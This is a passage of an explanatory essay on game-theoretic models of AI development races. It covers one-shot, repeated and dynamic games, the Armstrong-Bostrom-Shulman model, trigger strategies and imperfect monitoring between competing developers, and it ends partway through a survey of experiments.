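# One-shot and dynamic models of AI races

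## What one-shot race models leave out

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first with more capable artificial intelligence, and each can move faster by giving up safety, for example by testing for less time, having fewer people work on safeguards, or releasing earlier. Most of the reward for speed goes to whoever is ahead, but an accident with a powerful enough system could harm everyone. Economists and political scientists study these races with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. They want to know how much safety competitors will give up, and whether any will hold back when no court or treaty can make the others do the same.

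Many models of AI races simplify drastically by having each competitor choose only once how fast or how carefully to go, without seeing what the others choose. The outcome follows from those choices. Real developers release one system after another, watch what their rivals release, and can slow down or speed up in response. A small example shows why this difference might matter.

### Two developers, one choice

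A game consists of players, their options, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A strategy is a player's full plan of what to do. Here the players are two AI developers, A and B. Each can choose restraint, which means giving up speed for safety, or racing, which means developing at full speed with less safety. The payoffs represent how much a developer values an outcome, counting everything from profit and influence to the risk of disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

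| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by restraining.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium because each developer's strategy is the best response to the other's. Mutual restraint is not, because either developer could gain 2 by switching to racing. Promising restraint beforehand does not change the payoffs unless somebody can enforce the promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of the four payoffs alone (here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0), so the exact numbers do not matter as long as the players choose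 only once.

The best-known one-shot, or static, model of an AI race is that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but researchers still build new ones. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) begins with two countries that choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The countries accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. The paper later adds time to the game. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that above a critical market size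 firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

These games are one-shot because each player moves only once, even though the payoffs can cover a long period. The first-mover payoff of Abraham and colleagues, for example, adds up benefits over many future years.

One-shot races don't all have to come out like the table above. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, compares building alone with a mutual pause worth zero. If *W* is the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster and *p* the chance that the winner's AI causes one, then building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For a player who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 10%. Above it, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses, but still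 prefers to build if the other builds. The same thing happens in the two-developer table if the lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 2. The game becomes a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both sides hold back and another where both race.

I think this is right as far as it goes, but it moves the difficulty more than it removes it.

In a one-shot game, each side needs to know what the other will do, but neither can observe the other's choice before making its own. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same kind of coordination problem in a dynamic model, where a firm that stops can count on its rival seeing that it has stopped and reacting.

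### Repetition, and a state that accumulates

If A and B play the game in the table every year, they are in a repeated game, the simplest kind of dynamic game. A strategy must then cover every possible history of play. One example is a trigger strategy, which is to restrain until the other developer races, and race from then on. Against a rival using it, a developer that races first gains 2 that year (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3), so racing is no longer automatically the better choice. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this the centre of his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), where he explained that repetition works like an enforcement mechanism when enforceable contracts are missing.

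The distinction between one-shot and repeated play is as old as the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in succession, and they did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented that such play implied nothing about what would be rational in a single round.

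The weight a player gives to later years depends on its discount factor, which is how much it values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff in this one. The factor combines the player's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a developer values next year at 90% of this year and sees an 80% chance that the race will still be on. Its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so a payoff of 3 next year counts as 2.16 today, and a payoff of 3 the year after counts as about 1.56. As the factor approaches zero, either because the developer is impatient or because it expects the race to end soon, its choices in the repeated game become the same as in the one-shot game.

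A threat also has to be believable. In Aumann's example, Rowena can split money evenly, 10 for each player, or greedily, 100 for herself and 1 for Colin. Colin can accept the split or cancel it, and cancelling leaves both with nothing. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to cancel every split after a greedy one, and the threat deters Rowena as long as a dollar next year is worth at least about 90 cents to her today. But if she keeps splitting greedily anyway, cancelling costs Colin 1 each year, so he would rather accept.

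Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the test that catches such bluffs. It requires that no player gain by departing from its strategy after any history, including histories that the players meant never to reach. Colin's simple threat fails. The developers' threat to race for ever passes, since a developer whose rival is going to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. (Aumann adds that Colin's position is not hopeless: more elaborate strategies, which also punish a player for failing to punish, can make cooperation credible in his game too.)

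In a repeated game the payoff table never changes, so year ten looks exactly like year one, which is an odd way to model a technology race. The third structure adds a state, which is whatever carries over from one moment to the next, such as each side's capability or the level of safety knowledge. Present choices change the state, which in turn changes the payoffs of later choices.

The fixed payoff table of a one-shot model cannot show how danger grows as firms keep racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this growth. Each of two firms chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed pace, slower than a firm racing at full speed. Danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above that threshold.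 If safety advances at half of racing speed, a leader that starts level with the threshold and races for two years ends up one unit above it. The second year of racing is more dangerous than the first, and the leader must then pause for two years before safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh measure that danger by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ(*s*) is the hazard rate at time *s*, the probability of getting to time *t* without a disaster is

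$$\Pr(\text{no disaster by } t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds\right).$$

A constant hazard rate of 5% a year leaves about a 61% chance of surviving ten years. Modellers also have to decide where the hazard comes from. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capabilities above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so pausing improves safety slowly. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, so a pause in development ends it immediately.

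The hazard rate also affects the discount factor. If disaster ends the game, racing makes another round less likely and so reduces the weight of future rewards and punishments, an effect that a repeated game with a constant discount factor leaves out.

### What a single choice cannot represent

The most basic omission is a player's response to a rival. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, criticize many models of arms and technology races, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, for being static and having known endpoints. They argue that such models can't be used to study whether the threat of mutual racing would sustain restraint, how players' incentives will shift as the race goes on, or how expecting those shifts affects cooperation now.

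Repeated games let researchers pose these questions, but Stafford and Trager criticize them for lacking stocks of arms or knowledge that grow from one period to the next. They name one exception, a 2011 arms-race model by James Fearon, but he looked for equilibria in which players respond only to the current state and cannot punish past conduct. Stafford and Trager wanted one model with uncertain progress, growing knowledge, choices throughout and accidents that hurt everyone, and they knew of no earlier model that combined these.

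The criticism of one-shot race models is fair, but the critics' own model leaves out the choice of how much to invest in safety. Its players decide only whether to do research.

One-shot models also leave out learning. Nobody knows at the start of a race how hard alignment will be, meaning how hard it is to make a powerful system pursue the aims its developers intend. A player in a one-shot game can hold a belief about this but has no chance to revise it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead let players decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Waiting is then valuable because players can learn, but it risks letting the rival deploy first.

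Developers may also learn by deploying. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to think of AGI as a single discontinuous moment, for which developers could only practise. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. A one-shot model fits the older view much better than the newer one.

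One-shot models leave out reputation. They can include doubt about a rival's type, a private trait such as being unwilling ever to stop, but players have no past conduct by which to judge that rival. In a longer race, rivals have some reason to expect a developer that has kept its word for three years to keep it in the fourth, and to expect one that has raced on despite every alarm to continue doing so.

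One-shot models also leave out bargaining over time, for a similar reason. Suppose the leader offers to pay a laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager point out that a leader far enough ahead no longer has a reason to keep paying, and that a laggard who foresees this will refuse the deal from the start. This argument depends entirely on what the players expect to happen in later rounds.

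Finally, one-shot models leave out the players' influence on how long the race lasts. In Stafford and Trager's model, the race ends when a player reaches an unknown threshold of knowledge. More research brings that moment closer, so when players choose how much research to do, they also affect how much time they have left to reward or punish each other.

Adding time to a race model does not always favour restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. In Root's analysis, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike both made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when he added cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

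### When one choice is enough

A one-shot model is still the right one when each side makes its decisive choice once, without seeing the other's. For example, two governments might each decide in secret whether to launch a crash programme, and learn of the other's decision only when one programme has succeeded. Even if the work takes ten years, neither side can respond to the other in that time, so the calculation from the table applies unchanged. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI. If it arrives that way, with little warning and an insurmountable lead for the winner, modelling the race as a single simultaneous choice, as they do, may leave out very little.

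Visibility between rivals is a matter of degree, and the key measure is the detection lag, the time it takes one side to learn that the other has changed its conduct. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. This equilibrium does not exist when firms see each other's decisions immediately. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the lag arises because firms keep capabilities internal until deployment, and a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react.

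A race with many visible rounds can still end in a one-shot game. When a developer decides whether to switch on a system that would settle the contest, its rival has no later round in which to respond.

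## The one-shot race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. It assumes that this AI will be very powerful, and that a team that skimps more on precautions is more likely to cause a disaster. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute released the paper as an eight-page report, and the journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016. Later modellers of AI races have repeatedly returned to the report.

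### The set-up

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With enmity 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and with enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

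Capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, dropping every precaution offsets a capability gap of only a tenth of the range. If *μ* is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own.

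Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all teams' capabilities.

### How the runner-up sets the leader's safety

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can be and still win. Say it chooses safety *s*. If the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, the runner-up must make up the gap, so its own safety has to be just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. It prefers to undercut the leader when

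$$s-\Delta>(1-e)\,s,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can therefore hold its safety at Δ/*e* but no higher. Since safety cannot exceed 1, this gives the result in Armstrong and colleagues:

$$s_{\text{leader}}=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

When the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the gap stays the same, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

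At enmity 0.5, both teams would gain from full safety. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the runner-up could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8. At enmity 1, the runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins safely, so it would gain nothing from a pact unless it expects to lead in some other round.

Δ/*e* is the most careful equilibrium, but not the only one. A runner-up that is sure to lose is indifferent to its own safety level. If it picks a lower one, the leader's best reply is also lower, and in the example with enmity 0.5 the leader's safety level could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give a reason to pick the top of that range. They add some luck to the race, so the runner-up may win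 and therefore cares about its own safety level. The equilibrium is then unique, and it approaches Δ/*e* as the luck disappears.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Cutting safety by a small *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again with a cap of 1. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the same cap, so mainly the weak teams cut safety.

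Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. For *μ* = 2, the formulas yield:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues found this effect of information surprising. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble.

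The other two patterns have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if skill counts for little and enmity is low. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five teams is seldom weak.

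### What makes the model static

Each team sets its safety level once. Its capability comes from a draw, and nothing it does afterwards can add to it.

Everyone also knows exactly what safety buys, since *s* simply is the chance that the AI works, so there is nothing left to learn.

"Public information" covers rivals' capabilities, but not how careful they are being. Fudenberg and Koh therefore write that issues of observability and dynamic coordination do not arise in this model.

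Finally, the first AI ends the race. The winner never deploys a second system, and the losers never deploy at all.

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless describe a gradual process, which they call a ratchet, by which teams might reach the equilibrium. Each team cuts its safety a little, then a little more, in response to the others' cuts. Teams that can see and respond to each other's cuts could presumably also respond to restraint with restraint, but the model doesn't allow for that. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic process in a footnote as one possible refinement.

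### Luck, and what rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the enmity and the random capabilities but let two states compete in a race that the weaker one can win. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, state 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}},$$

where the *e* in the formula is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10.

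Revealing capabilities now makes states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their simulation, with enmity 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the order reverses at a decisiveness of 6. Below that, luck matters enough that a state gains little by cutting safety against an equal rival, but a weak state that knows only its own capability still takes the risk. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge.

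The 2013 warning about information therefore holds for one kind of race, and a developer would need to know which kind it is in. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when nobody yet knows what will work. Their main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining time accurately, and it spent heavily. The example fits the theory, but decisiveness rose during that race, and a model with a single choice has to treat it as fixed. The paper lists changing decisiveness among its possible extensions.

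Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause an accident. Their model lets the loser's safety count for up to half of the total, because rivals often run dangerous tests during the race. A state's caution slows it down as much as before, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival. When the loser's safety counts for half, with enmity 0.9 and no information, states below the cap choose only 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner's safety mattered.

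### How many competitors

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replace randomly drawn capabilities with budgets that firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the same total budget among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which makes the resulting AGI more dangerous. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on its danger reverses above the critical market size beyond which firms race at an expected loss. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because these firms can then spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated market.

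Polborn, one of the three authors, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a game in which every player deploys its own version of the technology, and everyone suffers a catastrophe if the least restrained version crosses an unknown threshold. A player more careful than the most reckless one gives up strength without lowering the risk, so all players end up at the same level of recklessness. With more rivals, a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, and Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst number. His condition for restraint supports this only when players care less about winning the prize than about avoiding the catastrophe. When they care more about winning, three rivals are under more pressure to be reckless than two.

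A single developer is safer than two in both Polborn's model and the 2013 model, but the models differ on whether two are safer than five. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In Polborn's model, however, a merger that leaves two rivals could reduce safety.

### Which one-shot game fits

The models so far give players no way to agree that nobody will build the technology. Abraham and colleagues' model doesn't either, since exactly one of its two countries always develops AGI. But its choice between a baseline and an accelerated programme is simpler, and shows what kind of game the countries are in. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from misalignment,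 misuse or conflict.

With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 12. If *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both stayed at the baseline. If *c* is 15, a country does best to stay at the baseline if its rival does. The game is then a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both countries stay at the baseline and one in which both accelerate.

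Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes, because the cost does not grow when the second country also accelerates. A country with an accelerating rival is already exposed to the danger and may as well improve its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues list this fixed cost among the assumptions that future work could change. If each accelerating country added its own cost of 15, the baseline would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the coordination problem would disappear.

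The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does allow a mutual pause, and similarly finds that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It responds to, among others, the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nobody can retaliate once a rival has a working superintelligence, so mutual restraint fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". According to the essay, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because it comes from comparing building alone with pausing together, and a player loses in neither case.

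That reply succeeds against Ash's number, but the ratio of victory to disaster is also disputable. One commenter noted that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to end ageing might value victory very highly, which would raise the threshold again. The author also assumes that only the winner's AI can go wrong, and grants that if a loser's AI could cause disaster too, a mutual pause might be the only equilibrium over a range of high probabilities. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions the arms-race picture more directly, arguing that going fast is not clearly good for the racer, even on selfish grounds.

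Which of these games applies depends on how good victory is compared with disaster, and on how much danger a second racer adds. Nobody has measured either, and rivals may disagree about them, though Abraham and colleagues assume they agree. If one country thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and the other thinks it is in a stag hunt, the first will race, and the second will too if it knows the first will.

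### What a single choice explains

The 2013 model explains, without representing time, why a cautious leader reduces safety when a rival catches up. At enmity 0.5, a gap of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, while a gap of 0.1 allows only 0.2, even though the leader's values are the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists competitive underinvestment in safety among the "familiar mechanisms" and sets out to measure its size.

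One-shot models can also explain why company heads warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, told UChicago Harris that a firm suffers in a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so while others race it may as well try to win. The same firm can sincerely ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure from its rivals.

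In their model, a firm could also benefit by convincingly committing to a slower and safer programme, since its competitors should then slow down too and all of them might be better off.

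## Restraint in a race repeated without a fixed end

In the two-developer table, each side gets 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race, but in a single round each does better by racing. If the developers play every year and never know which year will be the last, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the classic argument that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. They do this with trigger strategies, which revert to that one-shot equilibrium if anyone deviates.

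Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it replies as well as it can. In the table the floor is 1, since a developer can always race. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved more generally that in a repeated two-player game, any achievable pair of average payoffs above both floors can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

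Mutual restraint is only one such pair. Suppose A holds back every year while B repeatedly holds back for two years and races in the third. A averages 2 and B about 3.7, so patient developers could sustain this lopsided arrangement too. Racing every year is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, because nobody gains by holding back alone. The theorem therefore proves only that restraint is possible.

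The conditions for restraint are also demanding. The developers must play the same game each round, see what the other did, and not know of any final round, since nobody could punish racing in that round.

### How much the future must count

Let *T* be the temptation payoff from racing alone (5 in the table), *R* the reward for mutual restraint (3) and *P* the payoff when both race (1). The discount factor is *δ*. Against a rival with a trigger strategy, holding back for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Racing brings *T* now and *P* in every later round. Restraint holds if

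$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta},\quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

In the table this threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. Racing gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round, and at a discount factor of 0.5 all the later rounds together count as much as the present one. The change at the threshold is abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, below which the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

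A developer that values next year at 95% of this year and sees a 30% chance that the race ends each year has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so restraint holds. If it sees a 50% chance, the factor is 0.475 and restraint fails. The highest chance of ending at which restraint holds is about 47%. Greater patience would raise this limit only slightly, since at 50% even a perfectly patient developer would only just reach the threshold of 0.5.

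Whether a developer races depends as much on the payoffs as on the forecast, and nobody has measured the payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.75, and the developer at 0.665 would race too.

Permanent racing is a harsher punishment than the developers need to deter cheating. If each round counts 0.665 times as much as the one before, the next two rounds together count for 0.665 + 0.442 = 1.107 times the present one. Two rounds of mutual racing followed by a return to restraint are therefore enough to make a developer lose more than it gained by cheating. Fudenberg and Maskin use this kind of punishment for their two-player theorem. Both players punish each other for a fixed number of rounds, and restart the count if either deviates.

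### Seeing what a rival does

The threshold of 0.5 applies when a developer notices racing after one round. If racing goes unnoticed for two rounds, the racer gains 2 twice before its losses begin. The condition becomes *δ*² ≥ 0.5, so *δ* must be at least about 0.71, and the developer at 0.665 now races. Faster checking makes restraint easier to sustain. If rivals could observe each other every six months, a yearly factor of 0.665 would become a half-yearly factor of about 0.82, well above the threshold of 0.5.

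A developer may also be unsure why a rival's new system is surprisingly strong. The rival may have cut its testing, or it may have had a good idea. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem among firms that secretly keep output low to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls when a rival overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and when the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time before resuming their restraint.

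In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. Weak demand alone causes each price war. The firms still respond to low prices with a price war because otherwise a firm could cheat without being punished.

The same logic raises the threshold for the two developers. Suppose an alarm that both can see goes off with probability *a* when one of them races and with probability *f* when neither does, and that any alarm sets off permanent racing. If they learn nothing from their payoffs, restraint requires

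$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+a-2f}.$$

The threshold is 0.59 when *a* is 90% and *f* is 10%, and 0.83 when *a* is 60% and *f* is 20%. False alarms enter the formula twice because they make restraint less valuable and weaken the link between racing and punishment.

Green and Porter note that firms do best by accepting less than full monopoly profits in normal times, because this makes price wars rarer and shorter. Developers who can't observe each other's actions well might likewise do better with a moderate slowdown than with a strict one.

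The firms in that model all observe the same price. But if each AI developer relies on its own intelligence gathering, developer A may see signs of a violation that developer B doesn't know about. When A punishes B, B will then mistake the punishment for the first violation.

### More than two developers, and unequal ones

Friedman's threat works for any number of players, since everybody can go back to racing. If five developers face the same three payoffs as two, the threshold is still 0.5, but all five have to meet it. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of being patient enough, the probability that all of them are is 81% with two developers and 59% with five.

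Punishment also becomes cruder, as in Green and Porter's model, where firms cannot punish a suspect without hurting everyone because they all sell at the same price. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin need an extra condition that lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment. Their counterexample is a game in which all three players always get the same payoff, so nobody can hurt an offender without suffering equally. Punishing by returning to general racing doesn't require that condition, but more selective punishments do. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) likewise stresses the information people have and the rewards and punishments available to them.

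Unequal developers have different thresholds. Suppose the leader gets 6 from racing alone, 3 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual racing, while the laggard gets 4, 3 and 0. The leader's threshold is then 3/4 and the laggard's is 1/4. At 0.665, the laggard would be willing to hold back, but the leader would race.

An unequal deal can fix this. If restraint gives the leader 4 and the laggard 2, both thresholds become 0.5. The folk theorem permits such deals, but the two sides still have to agree on one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, pointed out that the more the future matters, the easier a deal is to enforce, but the harder each side will hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for longer.

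### After a breach

If B races for one year and permanent racing follows as threatened, both developers get 1 a year when they could have 3. Both would gain by forgetting the incident and returning to restraint, and if B expects this, the threat won't deter it. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such a threat, because it only requires that no player could gain by deviating alone.

One remedy is to let the injured side benefit from the punishment. If B breaks the restraint, it must hold back for two rounds while A races, and then both return to restraint. A gets 5 in each of those rounds, so it has no reason to skip them. B goes along because refusing would only restart the two rounds. With the payoffs in the table, this arrangement holds at discount factors of about 0.58 or higher, so it would work at 0.665. A single round of punishment would need a discount factor of at least 0.67.

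I doubt this is much of a remedy for AI developers. B would have to let A develop at full speed for two rounds, accept the danger, and trust A not to use its lead to finish the race.

### When racing can end the game

A risk of disaster can weaken restraint or support it, depending on what causes the disaster. Suppose first that there is a 25% chance of disaster each year whatever A and B do, perhaps because a third developer is racing. This shortens the expected future for everyone, so the factor of 0.665 falls to 0.665 × 0.75, or just under 0.5, and restraint fails.

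Now suppose that disaster can happen only in years when A or B races. Without this risk, restraint failed for the developer with a discount factor of 0.475, because holding back for ever is worth 5.71 to it and racing is worth 5.90. If each year of racing has a 20% chance of ending the game and leaving both developers with nothing afterwards, the value of racing falls to 5.61 and restraint holds. The payoffs in the table already count the harm a disaster does in the year it happens, so the fall comes from the later years that the developers might never reach.

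Worse consequences of mutual racing also lower the threshold in the trigger formula, but only up to a point. If the payoff when both race falls from 1 to −1, the formula gives a threshold of one third. But the threat behind that threshold is no longer credible, because a developer whose rival races now gets 0 by holding back but −1 by racing too.

So the danger has to be great enough to deter the first racer, but not so great that it deters the other from racing in retaliation. This is easier when a second racer adds little to the danger, as in Abraham and colleagues' model, where both countries bear the full risk as soon as one accelerates. That assumption made mutual acceleration very persistent in their one-shot game, and it would also make retaliation believable in a repeated one.

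### From tournaments to arms control

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) made these ideas popular far beyond economics. Axelrod (1992) recalled in *Citation Classic Commentary* that his interest in game theory came from a concern with international politics, especially nuclear war. He invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

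The tournament conditions favored cooperation much more than an AI race is likely to. In the second tournament, the chance of another round was 0.99654, for an expected length of 289 rounds, though the five game lengths Axelrod drew averaged 151. A race with a 30% chance of ending each year would last a little over three years on average.

Some of Axelrod's practical advice carries over better. He recommended breaking a large exchange into many small steps, so that neither side can gain much from a single betrayal compared with what it would put at risk. For AI developers, this might mean agreeing on one short pause or one set of tests at a time, and checking compliance before moving to the next.

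Downs and Rocke (1990) studied arms races directly in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*. Tacit bargaining means trying to influence a rival's policy through actions instead of diplomatic exchanges, to reach an outcome that requires both sides to cooperate voluntarily. For example, one state might cancel a missile programme and wait to see whether the other does something similar. The publisher's description calls this approach especially relevant to maintaining treaties, which makes sense because states often have no court to enforce the treaties they sign.

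An earlier article, *Arms Races and Cooperation* by Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), names four sources of uncertainty that complicate such efforts: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Misrepresentation and imperfect intelligence delay detection, while misinterpretation causes false alarms. Where control is weak, a government may break its side of the bargain without deciding to, for instance because a military service or a laboratory acts on its own.

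Tit-for-tat works badly when such mistakes occur. If A wrongly believes that B raced, A races in the next round, B copies A in the round after, and the two keep taking turns racing. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the pattern or makes it worse.

### What people do when theory allows restraint

Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it doesn't make sharp predictions. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) quote that remark and use experiments to narrow the predictions. They pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made about 157,000 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated games, each round was followed by another with a known probability. Most participants played many games, each with one partner from start to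 finish.

The survey compares first-round cooperation under two tests. The first is whether mutual cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The second is risk dominance, which holds if a trigger strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use a trigger strategy or always defect.

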